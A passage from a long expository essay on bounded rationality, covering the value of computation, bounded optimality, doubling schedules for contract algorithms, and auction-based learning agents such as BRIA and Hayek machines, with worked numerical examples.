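| Always run 22 trials | 22 | 0.620 | 0.400 |

The myopic policy loses very little here. Its losses can be much larger in other problems, especially when a decision has many options.

### How long an optimal agent can think

On average, an optimal agent performs no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by *c*, the cost of each computation. The agent could have acted at once, so its computations must on average improve the decision by at least their total cost, and they cannot improve it by more than perfect information would. In the example, learning the exact success rate would be worth 0.125, because half the time the rate is above 0.5, and then it averages 0.75. At a cost of 0.01 per trial, an optimal agent therefore runs at most 12.5 trials on average, and the actual average is 2.8.

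Hay and colleagues also prove that after *n* trials, however they turned out, one more has a myopic value of at most 1/(4(*n* + 3)). This bound starts at 1/12 and shrinks because each new trial moves the estimate less. Once the bound has fallen to *c*, the cost of a trial, a myopic agent would stop in every state that could still arise. Hay and colleagues show that an optimal agent stops then too, since no later trial could be worth more than *c*. An optimal agent therefore runs at most 1/(4*c*) − 3 trials, which is 22 when *c* is 0.01.

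This limit makes it possible to calculate the optimal policy exactly. With at most 22 trials, there are 276 combinations of successes and failures. A smaller penalty per trial raises the limit, so finding the optimal policy takes more calculation. At a penalty of 0.0001, the limit is 2,497 trials and there are about 3.1 million combinations.

Other problems have no fixed limit. In another example from Hay and colleagues, the known option is again worth 0.5, but the unknown option's success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. Each success doubles the odds in favour of 2/3, and each failure halves them, so after ten successes and ten failures the agent is as uncertain as it was at the start. It has the same choices and prospects as before and can't recover the resources it has already used, so if a trial was worth running at the start, another is worth running now.

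If each trial costs 0.005, for example, the optimal policy is to continue until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. The chance that two trials bring the agent back to a tie is 4/9 (Hay and colleagues give it as 1/3), so an agent following this policy will still be tied after 16 trials about once in 660 times. It will then run at least 18 trials. Knowing the true rate would have been worth 1/12 at the start, which is less than the cost of 17 trials. The agent will eventually stop with probability one, but there is no upper limit on how many trials it may need.

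### Simulations are not bandit trials

Hay and colleagues contrast these problems with bandit problems, which are named after slot machines. A gambler chooses among several machines with unknown payout rates, and with each play the gambler wins or loses money and learns something about the machine. The two kinds of problem look alike, and many game programs treat them as the same. UCT, a 2006 method that became the core of a successful Go program, uses a rule designed for bandit problems to choose which lines of play to simulate.

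A doctor who tries treatments on real patients has a strong reason to avoid one that looks bad, but a program that simulates the same treatments uses about as much computing time on a bad outcome as on a good one. Bandit rules therefore spend too few simulations on options that currently look poor but might turn out to be the best. They also have no stopping rule, because their designers assumed an endless series of plays. Hay and colleagues replaced the bandit rule for choosing among a Go program's immediate moves with estimates of the value of information, and the modified program usually beat the original.

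Another difference is that the value of examining one option can depend on the other options. John Gittins proved in 1979 that, in a large class of bandit problems, each machine can be given a score based only on its own record, and always playing the machine with the highest score is optimal. Hay and colleagues show that no such scores exist for computations in general. In their example, the first option is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and the second is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with each option's two values equally likely. Finding out the true value of either option lowers the agent's payoff by 0.2. The agent already knows the value of a third option.

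If the third option is worth 0, the agent should start by investigating the first option, which improves its expected payoff by 0.05 after costs, compared with 0.0125 for starting with the second. If the third option is worth 1, the agent should start with the second, for an improvement of 0.2 instead of 0.1375. Bad news about the second option is more useful in this case because the agent can take the third instead. The value of a computation therefore depends on all the agent's options, including those that the computation gives no information about, as with the third option here.

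### A forecast and a price

All these calculations need probabilities for results that nobody has computed yet. In the example with one unknown option, they come from the uniform prior. If the success rate were instead equally likely to be 0.45 or 0.55, one trial would be worth only 0.0025. If each trial also subtracted 0.01 from the agent's payoff, the agent should act without running any.

Russell's Othello program based its forecasts on statistics from other games about how further search had changed the values of positions. Protos could calculate in advance how much each subproblem would narrow its range. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, a paper from the Protos project, stresses that "incomplete characterizations" of a method's performance can be enough. But someone wondering whether another hour will produce a proof of a new conjecture may have no comparable record. A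 logical inductor's forecasts of its own future prices could fill this gap if they were accurate by the time of the decision. Russell expected that formulas for the value of computation would rarely be available for complex real-world decisions, and suggested learning that value from how much past computations had improved decisions.

The agent also needs a penalty for the time it spends computing. Horvitz set Protos's time penalties with the help of an emergency-room physician, and their effects on its behaviour are hard to predict. When Horvitz doubled the rate at which treatment for heart failure lost its value in the second case, Protos calculated for 113 seconds instead of 89. The faster loss increased the penalty for waiting, but it also moved the probability threshold. In the Othello matches, Russell adjusted the time penalty until the program played at least as well as its opponent.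 That is a sensible way to run a comparison, but it doesn't establish how much a second of computation is worth in Othello.

In a game with a fixed total time allowance, the program can't use time spent on this move for later ones. Hay and colleagues point out that by running a simulation now, the program therefore gives up the value of one more simulation later. To calculate this loss correctly, it would need to know the value of computations in positions it hasn't reached, and they doubt that anyone can estimate this accurately. For their Go program, they tried several fixed values for the loss and kept one with which the program won.

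## The view that the whole program should be chosen, not each computation

When Hay and colleagues tuned their Go program by trial, they were in effect choosing between programs by how well each one played. Russell and Subramanian had proposed this kind of test as the standard of rationality in 1995. They judge an agent's whole program by its results on a particular machine, and they leave open how the program chooses what to compute. They call the program that does best *bounded optimal*.

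### Four standards of rationality

Russell and Subramanian compare bounded optimality with three older standards, and chess under a tournament clock shows how they differ. A *perfectly rational* player makes the move with the highest expected utility at every instant. No real player can do this, because finding the move takes time.

A *calculatively rational* player eventually returns the move that was best when it started thinking. It might try to search every line to the end of the game and lose on time long before it finished. A *metalevel rational* player examines exactly the positions most worth examining before each move. This is Good's type II rationality, and it assumes that picking those positions takes no time. A *bounded-optimal* player runs whichever program scores the most points on average on its computer, with the clock running throughout.

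The last two standards coincide if designers write the program for one decision in one situation, but they differ when the same program has to handle many decisions, because it can't contain a sequence of computations prepared for each one.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) describes two main formal approaches to bounded rationality. One is to subtract a penalty for resource use from the agent's reward, as Hay and colleagues do. The other is to find the best solution within a limited set, as in bounded optimality.

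### What the formula means

Russell and Subramanian define the bounded-optimal program as

*l*<sub>opt</sub> = argmax<sub>*l* ∈ *L*(*M*)</sub> *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**).

*M* is the machine. At each time step it gives the program an observation, runs a limited number of instructions and carries out an action, which may be to do nothing. *L*(*M*) is the set of all programs that *M* can run. **E** is a set of environments the agent might face, each with a probability.

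*V* is the average utility, weighted by the probability of each environment, of everything that happens there when the program *l* runs on *M*. "Argmax" picks the program with the highest average. The utilities are the designer's, and the program doesn't need to represent them. The formula has no separate penalty for computation. The world keeps changing while the program computes, so a slow program loses utility through what happens in the meantime.

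A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2<sup>2<sup>26</sup></sup> programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of them don't play legal chess. Because the set is finite, at least one program has the best expected tournament score, though Russell and Subramanian do not say which.

The best program can change with the machine even if the task stays the same. Zhang (2026), in *Intelligence Under Time Constraints*, gives a made-up example in which a text arrives over four seconds, a question about it comes at the end, and the answer is due half a second later. Indexing the whole text as it arrives takes 3.25 seconds of processor time and always gives the right answer on time. Guessing the question in advance takes at most 2.75 seconds but works only 60% of the time. Indexing is the better program when 3.5 seconds of processor time are available, but 2.75 seconds is too short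 for indexing, so guessing becomes the best program on Zhang's list.

### Sorting mail

Russell and Subramanian's example is a machine that reads the address on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. If the next letter arrives before the machine has dealt with the current one, the machine jams. The machine gets a signal when a letter is about to arrive, and it can act immediately on the best answer it has.

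The machine has a set of procedures for reading addresses, each with a running time and a quality, which here is the probability of choosing the correct bin. A program is a fixed sequence of these procedures. The machine runs them in order and, when the signal comes or the sequence ends, follows the best one that has finished. Take three procedures from the paper:

- Fast takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2.
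- Medium takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5.
- Slow takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7.

If the deadline is known, the best program is the single procedure that gives the highest quality and finishes in time, which is Medium for a deadline of 6 seconds and Slow for a deadline of 8. If there is no deadline but every second carries a fixed penalty, the best program is the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting its total time penalty. All three procedures happen to yield 0.1 units of quality per second, so Slow is best when the penalty is less than 0.1 per second, and none of them is worth running when it is more.

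Sequences become useful when the deadline is uncertain. Let it fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds with equal probability:

| Program | Finishing times (seconds) | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 5 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 7 | 0.21 |
| Fast, then Medium | 2, 7 | 0.25 |
| Fast, then Slow | 2, 9 | 0.21 |

If the agent runs Fast and then Medium, there is a 50% chance that the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds, when only Fast has finished, and a 30% chance that it falls later, after both have finished. The expected quality is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running Medium alone gives the same expected quality, because running Fast first adds 0.1 by having an answer ready early but loses 0.1 by delaying Medium.

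If the procedures stay the same but the deadline is now either 3 or 10 seconds, with equal probability, Fast followed by Slow has an expected quality of 0.45, compared with 0.35 for Slow alone and 0.25 for Medium alone. No sequence can do better, because this one has the best possible answer ready at both times.

Searching every sequence soon becomes impractical. Russell and Subramanian prove that some optimal sequence always runs from shorter, worse procedures to longer, better ones. With 40 procedures, that still leaves about a trillion sequences. They give a method that builds the best sequence from shorter ones, in a number of steps proportional to the procedures' total running time multiplied by the square of the number of procedures. For 40 procedures that take 1 to 40 seconds, this is roughly 1.3 million steps.

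They tried the method on a simulated sorter with 40 neural networks of that kind. When letters arrived at an average of six a minute, the optimal sequence produced about 7% more utility per second than the best single network on the same hardware. In another test, its advantage grew as the arrival times became more variable. The accuracies came from a formula rather than real letters, so the 7% is weak evidence of what a post office would gain.

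### Allowing a faster machine

An exact optimum is fragile, since a program can lose its title to a rival that saves one instruction. Computer scientists have the same trouble with ordinary algorithms, and they usually ignore constant factors and compare how running times grow as problems get larger. Russell and Subramanian do something similar. A program *l* is *asymptotically bounded optimal* if there are numbers *k* and *n*<sub>0</sub> such that, for every rival *l*′ and every complexity *n* above *n*<sub>0</sub>,

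*V*\*(*l*, *kM*, *n*, **E**) ≥ *V*\*(*l*′, *M*, *n*, **E**).

Here *V*\* is the lowest utility that a program gets in any environment of complexity *n*, and *kM* is the same machine running *k* times as fast. The program must do at least as well on the faster machine as any other program does on the original. The same *k* must work for every other program and every large *n*.

For an ordinary algorithm, a machine four times as fast is equivalent to four times as much running time, but this isn't true when the value of an answer depends on when it comes. A mail sorter that took four times as long over each letter would miss its deadlines. Many of these programs also decide for themselves when to stop, so nobody can simply let them run longer. The definition therefore speeds up the machine instead of allowing more time. Slowing down the world around the machine by the same factor would have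 the same effect, but Russell and Subramanian consider this less realistic.

### Doubling when the deadline is unknown

This slack makes it possible to build one program that works under any deadline. *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes two kinds of algorithm that trade time for quality. An *interruptible* algorithm can return an answer whenever it is stopped. A *contract* algorithm must be given its running time in advance and may have no answer before that time is up. Contract algorithms are often easier to design.

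In 1991 Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein showed how to turn a contract algorithm into an interruptible one. Run it for 1 second, then start again and run it for 2, then 4, then 8, and keep the last finished answer. The worst time for an interruption is just before a run ends:

| Length of run | Ends at | Longest run finished before then | Elapsed time divided by that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
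| 4 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 31 | 8 | 3.875 |

The last column approaches 4 but never reaches it. So an agent interrupted at any time *t* after the first second has the result of a run that lasted at least *t*/4. On a machine four times as fast, it would do at least as well as an agent on the original machine that had known the deadline and planned a single run for it.

Growth rates other than doubling do worse. If each run is *b* times as long as the one before, *Competitive Sequencing with Noisy Advice* (2021) gives the worst-case ratio as *b*²/(*b* − 1), which is 4 for doubling and 4.5 for both *b* = 1.5 and *b* = 3. Slower growth uses too much time on runs that later ones replace, while faster growth risks losing more time to a run that never finishes. According to Bernstein and colleagues, Zilberstein and two co-authors proved in 1999 that no schedule on a single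 processor can have a ratio below 4. With two processors, the best possible ratio is about 2.6, and the best ratio approaches 1 as more processors are added.

Some knowledge of the deadline also helps. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) points out that multiplying the length of every run in a doubling schedule by the same number keeps the ratio at 4. An agent with a forecast can therefore scale its schedule so that a run ends just before the expected deadline. That run will have taken about half of the available time if the forecast is right, and the guarantee of a quarter holds even if it is wrong.

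Russell and Subramanian use doubling to build a "universal program", which runs the best programs for known deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on, one after another. For the three mail procedures, this means doing nothing, then running Fast twice, then Slow. On the original machine, Slow would finish only after 11 seconds. With deadlines spread evenly between 0 and 10 seconds, the universal program would have an expected quality of 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the best sequence.

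On a machine four times as fast, Fast first finishes after half a second and Slow after 2.75 seconds. The universal program then always has an answer at least as good as the one that Fast followed by Medium would have on the original machine. It still needs outside information to stop at the right time. If there is a deadline, a signal that it has arrived is enough. If each second of delay instead lowers utility by a fixed amount, the designer has to supply a level of quality at which the program should stop, because the right time to stop depends on that amount.

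### The case for choosing programs

The main attraction of bounded optimality is that the agent doesn't have to reason about its own reasoning at run time. The mail sorter never estimates the value of running another network, because it follows a sequence its designers worked out beforehand. A program may still estimate the value of each computation, as Russell's Othello program does, but the time this takes counts against its score like any other delay. Whether an agent should do any metareasoning therefore depends on which programs score highest, and no further level of reasoning is needed to decide it.

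Some program can always meet the standard of bounded optimality, because it compares only programs that the machine can run. Perfect rationality requires the right action at once, which may be impossible for any program. An essay on the website Edge gives the example of someone who works out that they should pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car. The conclusion is useless if it takes more than a few seconds to reach.

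This view also takes deadlines into account. A logical inductor can satisfy its criterion even if its beliefs are absurd on the one day that matters. A program that fails on that day loses utility in proportion to how likely the failure was and how much depended on it.

Choosing programs instead of actions can change which behaviour is rational. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better in any single round by betraying the other. If the game is repeated for a fixed number of rounds, players with unlimited reasoning power always betray in equilibrium. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that players with limited memory can reach an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate. Russell and Subramanian regard this as essentially a result about bounded optimality, with a limit on memory instead of speed.

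### The problem moves to the designer

A program can be the best one available even if nobody knows which one it is. Oesterheld and colleagues object that Russell and his co-authors have moved the decision problem "one level up", from the agent to whoever designs it. The designer has to know which environments the agent will face and how likely each is, and then search an enormous set of programs. This is usually much harder than any decision the agent will make.

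The choice between betting on a remote digit of pi (option A) and taking a sure 0.6 (option B) shows how much the formula assumes. One simple program always takes A, and another always takes B. If the digit is 1, the program that takes A earns 1, and no program can do better. So the formula selects a program that happens to make the right choice without computing the digit, and a designer who can't compute the digit can't tell which program that is.

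The designer could treat "the digit is 1" and "the digit is 0" as two possible environments with equal probabilities. The formula would then select B, as it should. But one of those environments is mathematically impossible, so the designer needs a theory of logical uncertainty to justify the probabilities. The problem is smaller if the agent will face bets on billions of different digits, because an 8-megabyte program has no room to store all the answers.

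Oesterheld and colleagues also warn that the designer may run into the paradoxes that choosing a whole program was supposed to avoid. In one of their examples, an agent can take 0.5 for sure or choose an option that pays 1 if the agent's program takes the 0.5 and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew everything its program implied would know which option it was going to choose, and the other option would then look better. A designer choosing between programs avoids this problem, because a program that takes the 0.5 earns 0.5 and one that takes the other option earns nothing. But if the payoff depends on a prediction of what the designer will do, the designer faces the same problem as the agent.

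*Embedded Agency* questions whether this outside view is available. To compare agents by placing each one in the same problem, somebody must already have divided the world into an agent and "the rest of the universe with a hole for the agent". An agent that is part of the world has to find that division for itself. The paper similarly criticizes an earlier theory by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, which relies on a superintelligent designer who chooses the agent from outside the universe.

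It also points out, in discussing another theory, that choosing a full set of responses means searching a much larger space than choosing one action. With two actions and 20 possible observations, there are about a million ways to assign an action to every observation. An agent that can barely choose between two actions could not search through them all.

### Replies

One answer is that the designer has far more time than the agent. Horvitz's web page *Bounded optimality* describes a design-time calculation that considers how a system will respond to a whole sequence of challenges. A sorter that handles six letters a minute around the clock handles more than three million a year, so even a small improvement can justify months of design work. This answer works well for mail sorters, and probably for most machines that do the same job many times. It doesn't help an agent that meets an unfamiliar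 problem with nobody to redesign it, because that agent has to choose its next program under the same time pressure as everything else it does.

Another answer is to prove results for restricted classes of programs, as Russell and Subramanian do. The universal program also reduces what a designer needs to know, because it doesn't need a forecast of the deadline, though it does need a machine four times as fast. But Russell and Subramanian's proofs for the mail sorter cover only fixed sequences of given procedures. A program that quickly checked each letter and sent the clearly printed ones to a fast network might do better on the same chip. Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve in a larger space of programs.

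The designer can also let the program learn. Russell and Subramanian describe a method that learns one procedure for each running time, estimates the quality of each, and assembles the best sequence. If every learned procedure is within 0.02 of the best one with the same running time, and every quality estimate is within 0.01 of the truth, the resulting program is within 0.04 of the bounded-optimal one. The method reaches this accuracy only with high probability, but for some kinds of procedure the number of examples it needs grows at most polynomially with the accuracy required and the complexity of the procedures.

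This reply weakens the objection considerably, since the designer no longer has to know which procedures are good. The theorem still assumes that the designer knows the running times and how the value of an answer depends on time. It also requires each new problem to come from the same distribution, whatever the agent did before. The learning takes place outside the agent, so it uses none of the agent's time. Russell and Subramanian note that if the agent had to do the learning itself, a small machine might never settle on one best program and would have to keep rewriting its current program as that program became obsolete.

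## The view that an agent should learn which ways of thinking keep their promises

An agent that must improve its own program as it works needs a way to tell good methods from bad ones. Oesterheld and colleagues propose a *boundedly rational inductive agent* (BRIA), which faces an endless series of decisions, tries out rules for making them, and follows the rules that yield the rewards they predict. Nobody has to find the best program in advance, but the agent's guarantees hold only in the long run.

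### Recommendations with promises attached

In each round, the agent gets a finite list of options, picks one, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define what reward the other options would have given.

A *hypothesis* is a rule that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for taking it. One simple hypothesis always recommends a sure payment and promises that amount. The designer chooses which hypotheses the agent must consider, such as all 8-megabyte programs or all programs that run within some time limit.

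A BRIA must meet two requirements. One is *no overestimation*, which means that the agent's average estimate over all rounds so far must not stay above its average reward in the long run. This is easy to satisfy, because even an agent that always takes a bad option can do it by giving low estimates.

The other requirement is *coverage*. An agent *rejects* a hypothesis in any round in which the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. It may do this a finite number of times without justification. If it does so infinitely often, it must have tested the hypothesis by taking the recommended option in some set of rounds *M*. The hypothesis's record after *T* rounds is

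∑<sub>*t* ∈ *M*, *t* ≤ *T*</sub> (*r*<sub>*t*</sub> − *h*<sub>*t*</sub>),

where *r*<sub>*t*</sub> is the reward and *h*<sub>*t*</sub> the promise. Over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis, this record must fall without limit. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 and earns 0.5 on average loses 0.4 per test, so the agent can go on rejecting it. A hypothesis that always earns exactly what it promises has a record of zero, and the agent can reject it only finitely often.

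The agent needs promises because average rewards can mislead it. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, each option is a number, and the agent receives the number it picks. Always picking the largest is best. But if the agent tries that rule mostly in rounds where every number is small, and a worse rule mostly in rounds with large numbers, the worse rule will have the higher average. A careful method of reasoning that an agent saves for hard problems could look bad for the same reason. Comparing each reward with a promise made for that round avoids this.

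### The auction

Oesterheld and colleagues build a BRIA by running an auction in every round. Each hypothesis starts with zero wealth and bids the reward it promises or its entire current wealth, whichever is smaller. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance. For example, the *i*th hypothesis on the list can receive 1/(*n* × *i*²) in round *n*. Each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit over time, but the total given out per round shrinks towards zero.

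In this example with invented numbers, each round repeats the earlier choice between a bet on a remote binary digit of pi and a sure 0.6, with a new digit each time. The first hypothesis on the list, Bold, always recommends the bet and promises 0.9. The third, Steady, always recommends the sure payment and promises 0.6. Before round 1,001, Bold has a wealth of 0.95 and Steady has 0.83. No other hypothesis bids more than 0.5, and the allowances are now too small to affect the second decimal place.

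| Round | Bold's wealth | Bold's bid | Steady's bid | Winner | Reward | Winner's wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Bold | 1 | 1.05 |
| 1,002 | 1.05 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Bold | 0 | 0.15 |
| 1,003 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.60 | Steady | 0.6 | 0.83 |

Bold's record on these two tests is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. It needs another 0.45 in allowances to outbid Steady, which takes about 570 rounds. Later waits tend to be longer because the allowances keep shrinking, but Bold always gets another chance eventually.

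The auction meets both requirements. A hypothesis can't bid more than it has, so the winners' combined losses can't exceed the total allowances. The allowances above total at most about 12.3 over the first 1,000 rounds, so the agent's estimates are at most about 0.012 too high on average. Over a million rounds, the limit is about 0.00002. As for coverage, a hypothesis can promise more than the winning bid only if it has too little wealth to bid its full promise. If it does so infinitely often, its losses in tests must have used up allowances that grow without limit.

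### What the theorems guarantee

Suppose that in every round an efficient program can identify an option and a minimum reward that the option is certain to pay. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a BRIA's average reward will, in the long run, be at least the average of these guaranteed rewards. The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends the option and promises the guaranteed amount. Because the option always pays at least that amount, the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. After that, the agent's estimates are at least as high as the guarantees. Since the agent doesn't overestimate on average in the long run, its average reward must also be at least as high as the average guarantee.

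A similar theorem covers options whose payoffs the agent can't predict. The payoffs may be fully determined, like digits of pi, as long as no procedure within the agent's computing power can pick out in advance an infinite set of rounds in which they average more or less than their stated means. If an efficient program can compute these means, a BRIA's average reward will be at least the average of the means. The proof uses hypotheses that promise slightly less than the mean. Over a long series of tests, they earn more than they promise, so the agent can't keep rejecting them.

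Oesterheld and colleagues apply this to a series of bets on pi. In round *t*, the agent can bet on the 2<sup>*t*</sup>th binary digit or take a sure payment that varies by round. By round 333, the digit is beyond the 10<sup>100</sup>th. If a BRIA covers the hypothesis "take the sure payment", its estimates must eventually be at least as high as that payment. If it also covers hypotheses that recommend betting on the digit and promise just under one half, its estimates must be at least one half in the limit.

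So the agent must earn, on average, at least the larger of one half and the sure payment. If it can't predict the digits, then in all but a vanishing share of rounds it must bet on the digit when the sure payment is below one half and take the payment when it is above. With payments spread evenly between 0 and 1, this policy averages 0.625, while always taking the payment averages 0.5. In the original choice between a remote digit and a sure 0.6, the agent correctly learns to take the 0.6, though it may get any particular early bet wrong.

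### What the auction computes before it chooses

Under the theory, the agent chooses among options, but it must first run the hypotheses, which are programs, to find out what they recommend and promise. In one version of the construction, a new hypothesis joins each round, so in round 1,000 the agent runs 999 programs to get their bids and then follows one. It never considers whether running a particular program is worth the time, which is the metalevel decision that the value of computation is meant to settle.

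A designer can let hypotheses join the auction more slowly. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the ratio of the agent's running time to the time limit on its hypotheses can grow as slowly as the designer likes. But slower entry also means that a good hypothesis may wait much longer for its first test. The auction doesn't determine the best rate of entry.

A BRIA also can't cover every hypothesis that it would have time to run itself. If it did, one of them could simulate the agent, recommend a different option from the one the agent was about to take, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis but could never test it, because their choices would always differ.

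Two rules that finish within the time limit count as equally good if they make the same promises and keep them, even if one takes a second and the other takes an hour. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that someone might hope for a theory of how best to use, say, ten hours on a particular computer for any given problem, but they write, without proof, that "such a theory cannot exist". For a fixed machine and a fixed set of environments, a bounded-optimal program exists, so their claim is more plausible if it is about finding the best use of the time in general.

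### Thinking times as options

The theorems apply to any finite list of options, so a designer can add options such as "think for *k* steps, then act" and subtract a penalty for the time from the reward. Suppose that in each round the agent can take a sure 0.6, bet on a new digit, or pay 0.1 to have a separate computer work out the digit before it chooses between the two. As in the single bet, the last option is worth 0.7 on average after the fee. If the agent is a BRIA that can't predict the digits before paying, and it covers hypotheses that promise just under 0.7 for this option, it must earn at least 0.7 per round on average in the long run. That requires paying for the computation in nearly every round.

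If the sure payment is 0.9 instead, paying for the computation yields only 0.85 on average, so the agent must learn to take the 0.9 at once. Calculating the value of information would lead to the same choices, but the agent learns them from rewards without needing to calculate it.

The same theorems cover rules that vary the thinking time with the problem. An efficient rule might recommend ten steps for crowded chess positions and two for simple ones. If an efficient program can also compute the rule's average reward, minus a penalty for thinking time, and the results are otherwise unpredictable, a BRIA will do at least as well as the rule in the long run. The agent doesn't need to know beforehand which rule is good, but some hypothesis has to promise close to the rule's actual average reward. If the rule earns 0.7 on average but every hypothesis that recommends it promises 0.5 or less, the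 theorems guarantee at most 0.5 from it.

The menu also limits what the agent can achieve. Suppose the agent repeatedly faces the earlier choice between a known and an unknown option, with a new success rate each round and 0.01 deducted from its payoff for each trial. A menu of fixed trial numbers can't guarantee more than the 0.573 from a single trial, slightly less than the optimal policy's 0.577. The designer could add policies that respond to results, but there are 458,330 of them even with at most five trials.

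A more serious problem is that the time charge applies only to thinking that the agent selects from the menu. Suppose a hypothesis has enough time to compute the digit before it bids. It can then promise 1 when the digit is 1 and 0.6 otherwise, without incurring the 0.1 charge. The agent must then average at least 0.8, by the first theorem, and the machine computes the digit in every round, even when the sure payment is 0.9 and knowing the digit isn't worth the 0.1 charge.

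To prevent this, the designer could set the limit on hypotheses too short for the computations on the menu. The designer could also penalize the auction's own running time. But if every option carries the same penalty, the ranking of the options stays the same, and the agent has no reason to run a smaller auction.

Even with a well-designed menu, the guarantees apply only in the long run. As with a logical inductor, any finite number of early rounds can go badly, so an agent could think far too long in each of its first million decisions and still be a BRIA.

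### Thinking that pays later

Choosing from a set of complete thinking plans works when the benefit comes in the same round as the thinking, but it often comes later. A mathematician may spend a day proving a lemma that is useful only the following week.

Suppose an agent can study for a reward of 0.5 or act for a reward of 0.6, which rises to 0.9 in the round after study. Alternating between the two averages 0.7, while always acting averages 0.6. But a hypothesis that always recommends acting can promise 0.9 after a round of study and 0.6 otherwise, and it will always keep its promise. A BRIA that covers this hypothesis must eventually give estimates at least that high. If the agent alternated, its estimates would average at least 0.75 and its rewards only 0.7, so it would overestimate. The criterion therefore requires the agent to stop studying in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

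Oesterheld and colleagues deliberately restrict the theory to immediate rewards. They mention that combinatorial auctions, in which bidders can bid on bundles, could let an agent optimize across several decisions, but they don't develop the idea.

An older kind of auction does reward preparation. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes the Hayek machine, which Eric Baum designed in the 1990s and named after the economist Friedrich Hayek. Small programs bid for the right to take the next action and collect any reward from it. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner, so a program can profit by creating a situation in which the next winner bids more than it did.

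In the digit example with a sure payment of 0.6, suppose one program buys the right to act, pays 0.1 to compute the digit, and resells the right. Competing buyers will bid up to 1 if the digit is 1 and up to 0.6 if it is 0. The first program receives up to 0.8 on average, so it can afford to bid 0.7 after paying the fee. A program that takes the sure payment without computing the digit can afford only 0.6, so the first program wins the auction. With a sure payment of 0.9, the first program can afford to bid only 0.85 and loses to the second, which can afford 0.9.

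According to Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, at equilibrium each program has an incentive to bid the total future reward the agent would get by acting optimally. When computations are among the actions, this bid includes their dynamic value, so a step that is useful only because of later steps can still be worth taking. They also cite a 2020 proof by Michael Chang and co-authors that, if the winner pays the second-highest bid, an equilibrium produces an optimal policy. But the proof doesn't show that a market of imperfect programs will reach such an equilibrium. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh list as an open problem whether BRIA's coverage results extend to these markets, which would ensure that the best policy is tested fairly.

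Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) tested a market of this type with language models in *Economy of Minds*. Their agents are copies of one model with different prompts. For mathematics problems, some agents plan, some carry out steps and some check results, each using about 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average. The agents pay one another as in the Hayek machine. Agents that run out of money leave the market, and the system creates new ones by altering the prompts of successful or failed agents.

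With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the market's best run solved 57.0% of the test problems, compared with 51.9% for a single agent that could write complete solutions. Its average run solved 43.9%. The market did better on questions about company filings, where it averaged 52.5% and a single agent with all the tools scored 45.0%. Without auctions, the market's average fell to 48.0%, and without new agents to replace failed ones, it fell to 26.0%. So the payments may help agents take useful intermediate steps, but most of the gain on this task seems to depend on replacing bad agents.

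The system also has weaker safeguards than a BRIA. Each agent's bid is fixed when it enters the market, at slightly more than the highest competing bid. This guarantees the agent one test, whereas a BRIA must keep testing any hypothesis that it keeps rejecting. Qi and colleagues have every agent consult the language model at each step to decide whether to bid, so a larger market requires more computation before anyone acts. The agents pay a flat rent, however much they compute.

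### A computer as part of the environment

In Vanessa Kosoy's proposal, originally called *Turing reinforcement learning*, an agent can act in the outside world, and its actions also include asking a computer to run any program for a limited time and report the output. Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from rewards which actions to take. The agent learns about programs much as it learns about everything else, by trying things and observing the results.

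This lets the agent prepare for later decisions. Imagine a lock whose code changes every minute according to a short program that takes an hour to run. A much longer program computes the same codes in a second. Because simple rules are easier to learn, the agent may need only a few observations to learn that the lock follows the short program, but that program runs too slowly to produce the code in time. Learning the long program from the lock alone would take a great many observations. If the agent uses its spare time to compare the two programs on many inputs, it can learn that they agree and then use the fast one. A BRIA gets no credit for this preparation, because the preparation earns no reward in the round in which it happens.

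*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) develops the proposal under the name *metacognitive agents*. It judges these agents by how well they achieve their goals in the outside world and requires them to decide which programs to run as they go along. A logical inductor instead takes theorems in a fixed order, which the agenda calls "bound to be astronomically inefficient". Metacognitive agents should also be able to use what they learn about programs to improve how they learn.

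The change of name has to do with *traps*, which are situations that an agent can't reverse. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes. But someone who tests a bridge by driving a heavy truck across it may not be able to try again. Running a program rarely does irreversible harm, so an agent that survives long enough can learn a great deal by trial and error about computations, including simulations of the bridge, before it takes a risk in the world.

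The agenda proposes research directions for such agents but does not give a finished algorithm. One starting point is work on how to learn automata, which are simple machines with a finite number of states. If a learner can run an unknown automaton on inputs of its choice and gets a counterexample whenever its current guess is wrong, it can identify the automaton with a number of queries that grows polynomially with the automaton's size. When the learner has to predict a series of outputs, its mistakes can serve as the counterexamples, so the number of mistakes is limited too. This guarantee is stronger than the one BRIA theory offers, because it limits the errors made along the way, but it covers a much narrower class of computations. Choosing the next query also takes computation.

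## The view that no optimal choice of thinking is available

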